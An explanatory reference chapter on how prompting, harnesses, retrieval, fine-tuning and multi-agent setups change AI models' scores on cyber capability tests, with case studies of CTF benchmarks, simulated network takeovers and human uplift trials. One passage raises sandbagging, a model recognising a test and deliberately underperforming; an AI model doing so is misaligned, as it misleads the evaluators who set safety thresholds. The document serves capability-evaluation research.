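# How Prompting, Tools, Retrieval, Fine-Tuning and Multi-Agent Systems Change Measured Cyber Capability

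## What a cyber capability test measures besides the model

In a cyber capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of computer security tasks to measure how much hacking it can do. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved, which depends on more than the model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, on the same 33 hacking puzzles inside five different pieces of control software. It solved 15 puzzles with two of them, 10 with two others, and 7 with the last. Each combination ran only once, so luck accounts for some of the spread, and the lowest-scoring software also stopped after 10 dollars of spending or 100 turns. Even so, a reader who saw only one of these scores could form a quite different idea of the model depending on which software was used.

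### Models, tools and the agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. Training sets its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators use token counts as a rough measure of how much work they let a model do. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anything outside it, such as the early part of a long session, has no effect on what the model writes next.

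On its own a model can only write. To act on a computer it writes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example a command for a terminal. Ordinary software picks up the call, runs the command and puts the output back into the context, and the model writes its next call. This cycle is the agent loop. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, the benchmark from which the 33 puzzles come, write it as three steps:

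- Act: (rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ)
- Execute: (sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

At step t the model receives the memory m and produces a response r, which contains an action a. The software carries out the action on the test machine, whose state changes from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, and returns an observation o. It then adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. Small choices in how the software updates the memory can matter a lot. The agent in *Cybench* kept only the first prompt and the last three responses and observations, so a clue found at step five was gone by step ten unless the model had copied it into its later responses.

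The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that runs the loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026) studies medical tasks, but its definition applies equally well to hacking. It defines a harness as three procedures, one for choosing what the model sees, one for carrying out the model's actions, and one for deciding when the episode ends. The paper writes an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness. Testing a model on a hacking task always requires choosing a harness too.

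### Question sets, puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest tests are question sets. The evaluator asks the model about security concepts, or shows it a fragment of code, and compares its answer with a key. These tests take few resources to run and need hardly any harness. They measure knowledge, but a model that can name a weakness may still be unable to exploit it on a live machine.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, the model has to find a weakness in a small target system and use it to reach a secret string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took 40 of these puzzles from four human competitions. Each puzzle has a written description, starter files and a program that awards 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve the puzzle, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Because all-or-nothing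 scoring hides partial progress, they also split each puzzle into subtasks with their own questions.

In 2024, the tested models solved, without subtasks as hints, only puzzles that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. That result is long out of date. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33 puzzles and alias3 solved 28, counting a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. By the same count, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 16 for alias2-mini. The number of whole puzzles solved from this set no longer distinguishes the strongest models.

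A CTF puzzle mostly tests one skill in isolation. Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines in which an agent has to chain many steps, as a real intruder would. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first survey to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators can give partial scores on a range by counting the steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps.

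Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Each attempt on the range could use up to 100 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million or 50 million on AISI's CTF puzzles. The range was also an easy target in some respects, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI has since made the targets harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

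The closer a test comes to a real attack, the harder its failures are to interpret. A wrong answer in a question set points to a gap in knowledge. When a model stalls halfway through a cyber range, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that these two causes cannot be distinguished from the record of steps completed.

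### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, placing the model in an agent harness, and having several copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The elicitation setting is everything the evaluator chooses about how the model is set up and run, including these techniques, the budget and any changes to the weights.

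Under-elicitation occurs when the test setup keeps a model's score below what it could reach. The best-known cyber example appears in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test cases for one common kind of memory error in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then ran the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

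That model is now very old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help from their harness. The problem remains, though. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, AISI wrote that its setup probably understated the models' maximum capability slightly because it had not tuned the setup to them.

### The score as a function of its setting

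For a fixed set of tasks, the score can be written as a function:

S(model, weights changed, harness, information, agents, budget, safeguards)

- The model is the released system under test, down to the exact version.
- Weights changed covers fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the released weights.
- The harness is the software that builds the model's context, including the wording of the prompt, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop.
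- Information means whatever the model can draw on beyond the task itself, such as web pages or documents that a search places in its context (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).
- Agents is the number of model instances with separate contexts, together with the way in which software or another model coordinates them.
- The budget is the allowance of tokens, turns, time, money and attempts for each task.
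- Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with an attack, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output, and an evaluator may test with them on or off.

If pⱼ is the probability that the whole arrangement solves task j, then S is the average of the pⱼ over all N tasks:

S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

A published score is an estimate of S. Model output varies between runs, so a second run under identical conditions usually gives a somewhat different count. With 33 puzzles and one run each, chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of up to about three puzzles, if the puzzles are independent. Coding tests have the same problem. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on 45 hard programming tasks and found that repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as switching to a different harness.

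The notation also makes it easier to see what a comparison has varied. In the five-harness study, the weakest harness had its own spending and turn limits, so the budget changed along with the harness, and the drop from 15 to 7 cannot be attributed to the harness alone. The same problem arises when two companies publish scores for their own models in their own harnesses with their own budgets. Several arguments of S differ between such scores, and a reader cannot separate their effects.

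An evaluator should choose which parts of the setup to hold fixed based on what the test is meant to measure. When the aim is to learn about the underlying model, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models in several harnesses and not crediting a model with the advantages of one harness. When the aim is to learn about a finished product, the harness is part of what is being tested. A score gathered for one aim can mislead when someone uses it for the other.

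Safeguards also affect test scores, because a refusal normally counts as a failure even though it is not evidence of a lack of skill. AISI found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. In the Zero Energy tests, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores are evidence of what the models can do. AISI states that these scores do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

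### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Saying that a model can do something means that it does it in at least one setting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities in this way, as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model's full capability on a set of tasks would be its highest score across all the settings that anyone could construct. A test measures the score in only one setting, so it gives a lower bound on full capability but no upper bound.

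Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. More training, a better harness or a new way of using the model could each turn a failure into a success, and evaluators have no principled method for checking that they have already found the best setting. They also raise the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability.

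When Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, AISI wrote that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the rest. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not show that the earlier version could have done it, because the model had also changed. The GPT-4 Turbo case is clearer evidence because the model stayed the same.

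If capable evaluators try many strong settings and the model fails in all of them, that is evidence that an attacker with fewer resources would fail too. For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators only need to be better at getting results out of the model than the attackers they are worried about. They think this is achievable in principle but that evaluations in 2024 fell short of it. Staying ahead of amateurs is easier than staying ahead of a state, and it becomes harder once attackers have the model's weights, because they can then do anything to the model that the evaluators can.

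Success on a test proves ability only in that test's setting. Finishing "The Last Ones" shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not how it would fare against active defenders. Without safeguards, a high score may measure only how well a model finds existing answers. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the programming problem they were meant to solve. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues similarly deleted stray copies of their puzzles' flags from the target machines before each run.

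### Who relies on the scores

AI developers use cyber scores to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically commit a company to specific measures once a model reaches a predefined risk threshold. If a test doesn't draw out a model's full capability, a dangerous model can score below that threshold. Government institutes also run tests, and AISI uses its elicitation work to inform the UK government about AI risks.

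Policymakers and defenders mostly receive the results second-hand, often as a headline figure without the test conditions. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

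## Where conventional use ends

To measure how much retrieval, fine-tuning or a better harness adds to a model's score, an evaluator needs the same model's score without it. People often call this baseline "default", "standard" or "conventional" use. These terms are vague because ordinary use in late 2026 includes chatbots that search the web, coding programs that run commands and bare models that answer a single question.

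### The lack of a standard definition

No standard definition of conventional use seems to exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide's glossary defines capability elicitation, inference settings and AI agents, but has no entry for conventional or default use. The guide warns that a model may have abilities it does not display "under default settings", but does not define those settings. It also excludes tests of agents, which make up most of the harder cyber tests.

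The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, has no such entry either. Its definition of "model" is broad enough to cover versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with different tools. That makes sense for a regulator, since any of those versions could cause harm, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the fine-tuning or the tools added.

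The wider vocabulary is still unsettled. In a January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked which other common terms the field should standardize. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that even "harness" has no agreed definition.

### A working definition

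In this reference's own definition, conventional use means prompting a released model as supplied, with no added training or document retrieval and no coordination of several agents.

"As supplied" refers to the weights at release, including the effects of any training the developer did before then. It excludes search tools, control software and helper agents, even when the vendor builds them into its product and switches them on. The baseline is limited to the weights because vendors build very different products around their models, and a baseline that included those additions would differ from vendor to vendor.

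A setting can depart from conventional use in four ways, depending on which part it alters:

- Weights: someone trains the released model further (fine-tuning).
- Information: a search selects documents for the task at hand and places them in the context (retrieval).
- Control flow: the software does more than pass commands and results back and forth, for example by imposing a plan, checking answers or choosing between them (a more elaborate harness).
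- Number of contexts: several model instances, each with its own context, work on the task under some form of coordination (multi-agent orchestration).

The prompt, the budget and the safeguards are not on this list because every test has some version of each. They have no natural zero, so the evaluator has to choose a setting for each and state it.

Many systems depart from conventional use in more than one way. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026) added retrieval to fine-tuned security models and compared several retrieval methods on five queries about MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It left the comparison with standard models to future work. Its results can therefore help rank the retrieval methods, but they do not show how much the whole system gains over conventional use or how much of any gain comes from training. *AttackQA* (2024), a study of security question answering,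 separated the effects of training and retrieval more clearly by giving base and fine-tuned models the same prompt template with five retrieved documents.

Control flow and the number of contexts are easy to confuse because software coordinates the work in both cases. NIST (2026), in a request for information on agent security, notes that larger agent systems may contain several sub-agents, with software coordinating their interactions. An evaluator can distinguish the two by checking the logs for a second context opened during the run. A multi-agent system nearly always changes the control flow too, because something has to divide the work and collect the results.

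### How this compares with other lists

AISI's list of elicitation techniques ranges from planning prompts to several cooperating copies of a model, and overlaps with much of what this report covers. AISI compares them all with "a simple query", so it counts even a prompt that encourages planning as elicitation. Under the definition above, such a prompt is still conventional use because the evaluator has only changed the wording.

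AISI also groups the command line and the internet together as external tools. It is better to separate them in cyber tests, because a command line lets the model act on the test machine, while internet access also brings in outside information, possibly including a published solution. AISI's list omits fine-tuning, which the EU code includes among its examples of elicitation. This omission matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further.

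*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead divides cyberattack agents into models, perception, memory, reasoning and planning, and actions, and treats collaboration between agents separately. This division works well for describing how people build such agents, but it is less convenient for measurement because the memory module includes both security knowledge learned in training and information the agent gathers during a run. An evaluator can delete an agent's notes between runs, but removing knowledge learned in training would require changing the model's weights.

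### Why one baseline is not enough

A simple query is a sensible baseline for a question set, but it is almost useless for a task that requires breaking into a live machine, because a model that cannot run commands will score zero however much it knows. Giving every model a command line does not provide a common baseline either, because models could then run code to answer the knowledge questions, and the question set would no longer measure what they can answer unaided.

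*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates agents from single-shot model calls by whether the system works in a closed loop with its environment. The two baselines follow the same division. In the chat baseline, the model writes text but cannot run anything. In the minimal-agent baseline, one model runs commands in a simple loop with a fixed set of basic tools.

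| Component | Chat baseline | Minimal-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact released version, no further training | Same |
| Prompt | Fixed wording | Fixed wording, plus descriptions of the tools |
| Information | The task's text and files | The same, plus whatever the agent finds on the test machines |
| Tools | None | A fixed basic set, such as a command line and a file editor |
| Control flow | The model answers and stops | The software runs each command, returns the output and repeats until an answer or a limit |
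| Contexts | One | One |
| Attempts | One per score | One per score |
| Budget, reasoning effort, safeguards | Chosen and stated | Chosen and stated |

"One per score" allows repeated runs. An evaluator can run each task ten times and report the average, which still estimates how the model does in one attempt.

The choice of baseline affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose a multi-agent system solves 60% of a set of puzzles, a minimal agent with a command line solves 50%, and the same model in a chat window solves 5%. A developer who compares the multi-agent system with the chat window could report a twelvefold gain, but most of that gain comes from giving the model a command line. A fair estimate of what several agents add would compare the multi-agent system with the minimal agent, which gives a gain of 10 percentage points.

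Even a minimal agent requires choices about what to do when the context window fills up and where to cut off very long command output. The agent in *Cybench*, which kept only the last three responses and observations, would qualify as minimal. So would one that kept the entire session until it ran out of room, but the two could get different scores. A paper should therefore describe the loop it used as well as calling it minimal.

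### Hard cases

#### A chat product that searches the web by itself

If a chatbot runs a web search, the result falls outside the chat baseline even if the user didn't ask for one, because the search is a tool call and brings in information that may not be in the weights. Guo and colleagues make the related point that prompting can change how someone asks but cannot by itself supply knowledge the model lacks.

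This ruling also has a practical basis, since web pages change and the same model could score higher next month because someone has published a solution. The evaluator should switch the search off or use an API that leaves it out. If neither is possible, the evaluator should label the score as that of a chat product with retrieval on a particular date.

#### A pasted manual and a searched one

Pasting the full manual for a network device into the prompt still counts as conventional use, provided that the evaluator chose the manual without looking at the test tasks and uses the same text for all of them. Building a search over the same manual that gives the model a few passages for each task is a departure from conventional use in the information the model receives.

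Retrieval differs from pasting a whole manual into the prompt because it involves selecting text. A search can find the right passage or miss it, so the score depends partly on how good the search is. Pasting the whole manual avoids this dependence, and another evaluator can reproduce it by copying the text. An evaluator cannot tell from the prompt alone which method was used. In *AttackQA*, a retrieval model picked the five documents and the template put them into the prompt, so the language model received one long piece of text. An expert who picks out five relevant pages by hand for each task is also doing retrieval, because the expert is selecting the text.

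This ruling is somewhat uncomfortable, because a pasted manual could raise the score more than a bad search would. The evaluator therefore has to list the manual as part of the prompt, and should not treat the score as equivalent to one obtained without it. If the manual fits in the context window, a run with it pasted in is also a useful comparison for retrieval studies, because it helps separate the benefit of having the manual from the benefit of searching it.

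#### A long system prompt written by an expert

A system prompt is the instructions and background that the model receives before the user's first message. Even a long one written by a security expert falls within conventional use, because it does not change the weights, the loop or the number of contexts. Any rule based on the prompt's length or the writer's skill would also need an arbitrary cut-off.

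Such a prompt can still contain a lot of expertise. Gertler and colleagues treat lasting instructions and procedures, or "operational knowledge", as a separate component of the harness, and note that an agent can stall without them even when it has all the facts about its task. So the expert must write the prompt without seeing the test tasks, as with the manual. An expert who keeps adjusting the wording until the agent succeeds at those tasks is giving it hints about them, which is a departure in information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

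#### A coding agent that starts subagents unasked

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "often spawns subagents on its own", according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns only its relevant results to the main conversation. A run that uses subagents is a multi-agent run, whether the user or Claude Code decided to spawn them, because the measured score depends on how much work the separate contexts can do, and that is the same in either case.

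An evaluator who wants a minimal-agent baseline should therefore disable subagents and confirm in the logs that none started. That may not be enough, because commercial coding agents usually have other additions. In an illustrative record based on Claude Code's public documentation, Gertler and colleagues list a plan-then-execute procedure, automatic shortening of the context when it is nearly full, and memory that persists between sessions. Persistent memory is a particular problem in testing because an agent could use what it learned on one attempt in the next. With subagents off, the product has one context, but its control flow still differs from the baseline's.

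#### A model trained for security work

Some developers release models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Testing such a model as released is conventional use, because nobody has changed its weights since release. But if a study measures what the security training achieved, the baseline is the model before that training, and the security model departs from conventional use because its weights have changed.

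The same rule applies to models fine-tuned by third parties. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it under a new name, an evaluator can test it as a released model but should name the parent model. Evaluators who do the fine-tuning themselves have gone beyond conventional use.

Comparing a security model with unrelated general models does not show the effect of its security training. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) tested small open-weight models on a simulated attack, with 200 episodes per model. The best security-trained model, Foundation-Sec-8B, succeeded in 6.5% of episodes, and the best general reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in 30%. This gap does not show that security training hurts, because QwQ-32B has about four times as many parameters, and the paper warns that size confounds the reasoning models' advantage.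 Neither model is close to the frontier in late 2026, so the scores do not show what current systems can do.

#### One model called fifty times, with the best answer kept

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 50, this comes to about 64%. Keeping the best of fifty answers can make a model that nearly always fails look fairly reliable, so the result is not a one-attempt baseline.

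When a model gives fifty answers to one task, the part of the setup that has changed depends on how those answers are used. If the scoring program counts the task as solved when any of the fifty is right, the evaluator has increased the budget of attempts, and the weights, information and loop are the same as before. If software chooses one answer to submit, such as the most common one, the control flow has changed. If another model instance reads all fifty and chooses, the number of contexts has changed too, because that instance is using the others' answers.

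A person with fifty candidate answers benefits only if they can tell which one works. This is easy on a capture-the-flag puzzle because the competition server accepts or rejects each flag. A real target may not give such a clear signal, and failed attempts may alert its defenders.

A similar effect appears when an evaluator pools results from different harnesses. *CyberGym (2025)*, a benchmark of real software flaws, ran GPT-4.1 in several agent harnesses. The share of tasks solved by at least one harness was 18.4%, nearly double the share solved by the best single harness. These scores are old, but the gap shows how much the counting rule can matter.

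### Does the line move?

Any definition of conventional use could soon be out of date, because vendors keep turning special techniques into ordinary features. In March 2026, for example, the software developer Willison (2026) called subagents "widely supported" and linked to documentation for seven products that offered them.

Defaults also change within a single product. What appears to be the earlier version of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes multi-agent work as an experimental feature that users had to switch on, after which Codex decided for itself when to start a new agent. In another version, the feature is on by default, but Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this rule lasted until version 0.142, from June 2026, which introduced a choice of delegation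 modes. "Codex with default settings" could therefore mean at least two arrangements, depending on the version.

The best way to define a baseline is to list its components and give a date. The word "conventional" is then only a label for that list. A description might read: "minimal-agent baseline, December 2026; exact model version; one context; command line and file editor; no web access; 2 million tokens; one attempt". If the vendor adds subagents to its product the following month, this baseline stays the same. A reader who now considers subagents conventional can still use the score, even if they disagree with the label.

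This reply works well against changes in products but less well when techniques move into the weights. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself. A list of components cannot show this shift, because an older model and a newer one can have identical entries even if the newer one does unprompted what once needed special software. The comparison is still valid. If an elaborate harness adds 20 points to an older model and 2 points to a newer one, the smaller gain may mean that the newer model has learned to do what the harness does.

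A harder problem is that the minimal loop may put some models at a disadvantage. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train models together with particular harnesses, so the boundary between the two is not always sharp. For example, a model trained to use its vendor's own editing tool may do worse with a generic one, and its baseline score would then understate how well it performs in the product people use. A neutral loop that avoids this probably doesn't exist, but running a second simple harness is a reasonable check.

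The list can also be incomplete. An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers may not know about a hidden system prompt or a change in how the company runs the model. The International Network's guide notes that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they allow a shorter context or store the weights at lower precision. Recording the provider and the date makes such differences easier to trace but does not remove them. An evaluator can keep the exact file of an open-weight model and rerun the test years later, but a company may withdraw a closed model, and its baseline then can't be rerun.

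Finally, a fixed baseline becomes less representative as ordinary use changes, for example if most people come to use coding agents with subagents while the test still uses one context. The EU code calls for developers to match both the setting in which they expect people to use the model and the abilities of likely misusers, and a frozen baseline may match neither. Evaluators who care about ordinary use should run the vendor's current product as a separate setting, record its version and date, and keep the fixed baseline for comparisons over time.

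## Prompting alone: question sets, single answers and human helpers

In the chat baseline, the model receives one prompt and writes one reply, which a scoring program or a human grader marks. The agent loop stops after its first step, so the model gets no feedback if a command fails or its guess about the target is wrong.

This setting can measure what a model knows, whether the code it writes works when someone else runs it, and how useful its advice is to a person. It can't measure how well the model recovers from errors, or whether it can complete a long chain of steps that each depend on the previous result.

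### Knowledge tests

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) consists of multiple-choice tests built from practice questions for professional security certificates. Each prompt showed the model five example questions from the same field before the real one. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. The paper used 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, as a stand-in for human expertise.

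On two older sets of general security questions, the leading models scored at or near 100%, and the best models also passed the Cisco networking questions. They did worse on specialised material. The best score on questions about configuring Fortinet products was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the questions on ISA/IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, with 81%. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

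The ISA/IEC 62443 set has only 53 questions. The one model that passed answered 43 correctly (81%) and would have failed with 42 (79%). The questions came from free exam-preparation websites. Keppler and colleagues note that users of these sites tend to share questions they found hard or surprising, which may lower the scores. Models may also have seen some of the questions in training, which would raise the scores.

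Keppler and colleagues think the gap comes from the training data, because the web has plenty of general security material but few vendor manuals and formal standards. If so, a low score on the specialised sets mostly means the model lacks information that someone could supply by giving it the manual.

### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, tested Nova Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on public security question sets for knowledge and 40 public CTF puzzles for practical skill. They scored the share solved "in a single response". Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions but no better on the puzzles. Amazon's team concluded that the model's greater knowledge had not made it better at carrying out real attacks.

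The meaning of "a single response" is unclear here. According to the paper, Nova Premier solved one easy puzzle by unpacking a compressed program, running it and reading out the flag. A model that only writes text could not have done this, so at least some runs apparently included tools, and the phrase may mean one attempt per puzzle. The paper lists neither the tools nor a turn limit, so the score could belong to the chat baseline or to something closer to the minimal-agent baseline.

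Safeguards make the result even harder to interpret. On another puzzle, Nova Premier had planned a solution when a content filter stopped it from writing the final part. On several more, it outlined a sound approach but never carried it out, which Krishna and colleagues attribute largely to safety training. If they are right, the flat puzzle score is evidence about the model's safeguards and does little to support their conclusion about its ability. But the model may have been unable to do the detailed work. Running the same puzzles with safeguards off would help settle this. METR, an outside evaluation group that reviewed the part of the assessment on automated AI research, recommended reruns of this kind for some of the tests in that part.

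Amazon's internal security teams also ran expert-led studies. Over many turns, they tried to use the model to develop malware that evades detection and to find flaws in older, unpatched versions of open-source software. They reported that the model deflected requests or filters intervened when the conversation reached advanced evasion techniques, and they judged the model to be within Amazon's safety threshold. The paper describes no comparison group working without the model, so these studies can't show how much it added to what the experts could already do.

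### What a low single-response score supports

Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. If it has to write the whole solution in one go, its chance of success is

qⁿ

If it sees the result of each step and can try each one up to r times, its chance is

(1 − (1 − q)ʳ)ⁿ

With q = 80% and ten steps, the first formula gives about 11%. With up to three tries per step, the second gives about 92% for an equally skilled model. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that failures are visible and that a failed try does no harm, so it probably overstates how well the loop does. But when a task depends on information that only the target machine can provide, a single reply will nearly always fail, however skilled the model is.

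A low single-response score therefore suggests that someone who pastes in the task and uses the first reply unchanged will seldom succeed. It is weak evidence of how well users would do if they gave the model a tool loop or kept telling it what went wrong. A high score is much more informative, because the model succeeded without any feedback.

### A person in place of the loop

A person with a chatbot can supply the missing feedback by running the suggested commands and pasting in the output. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded people doing this at a university CTF competition, where 41 participants had access to an AI assistant. The median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant sending back the result was 23 seconds, and participants almost never rejected a command. (The assistant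 also had some tools and a document store, so this was not a pure chat baseline.)

The usual measure for this setting is uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

The control group, which works without the model, should have ordinary search tools because a real attacker has them. Suppose people solve 10% of tasks with no help, 30% with a search engine, and 35% with a search engine and a model. The model adds 5 points over search alone, but a comparison with no help would show a gain of 25. A search-only control group is becoming harder to set up because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. The evaluator has to block these answers or report that the control group saw them.

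Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a competition in which about 73% of 120 AI-agent teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The 27-point gap is not an estimate of uplift, because the teams were not randomly assigned and those with agents may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

### Uplift trials in cybersecurity

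DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment from June 2023 in which people played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study that Meta ran for Llama 3 405B with 62 volunteers from its staff. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical people from other fields. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model.

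The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their results with the model, and meetings that cut into the second hour may have worsened them. Randomising the order would have balanced out such effects. The model is long out of date, so the study is mainly useful for its design.

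In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two unfamiliar programs, one with a model's help and one without. They randomly chose which program each participant analysed with help. They then scored each participant's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. With models from the GPT-4o period, novices' score per unit of time rose by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level, while experts gained little. The study measured understanding, and participants did not have to carry out an attack.

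Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, compared novices who received AI-written code with novices who had only the internet. Over 101 attempts by 38 people, the group with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found that the group with the code got further, but the difference was not statistically significant.

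*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the trial randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimated increases in chain completion were not statistically significant.

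That is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains with or without AI, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on them. Even the 18-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. For instance, with 40 novices in each group and completion rates of 21% and 39%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain, which suggests the models mainly helped people get started.

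### When uplift and autonomous success diverge

A model can do well alone and still give people little uplift. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up to the RAND trial covering AI capabilities as of April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a person stepping in only when a process hung. People with 2025 chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours. Both the models and the setting had changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the tool loop. In at least one case, a model built on progress that another model had left on the target, so the runs were not all independent.

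Tang and colleagues made a closer comparison by running autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, with the same Claude models that the participants could use. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model would have placed second among the human teams. Picking the best of 12 afterwards overstates how well the agents did, and the worst combination solved only one challenge. Still, the result shows that people can get much less out of a model than a good harness does. Tang and colleagues attribute this to poor prompts and missing context.

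Conversely, a person can get a model past a point where it would fail alone. After the competition, the winning agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It solved two more, enough for first place. In one, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a display its machine lacked, until a person told it to examine the code instead. The developers knew in advance which challenges needed help, and the agent got extra attempts, so the gain overstates what a person would add in a live competition.

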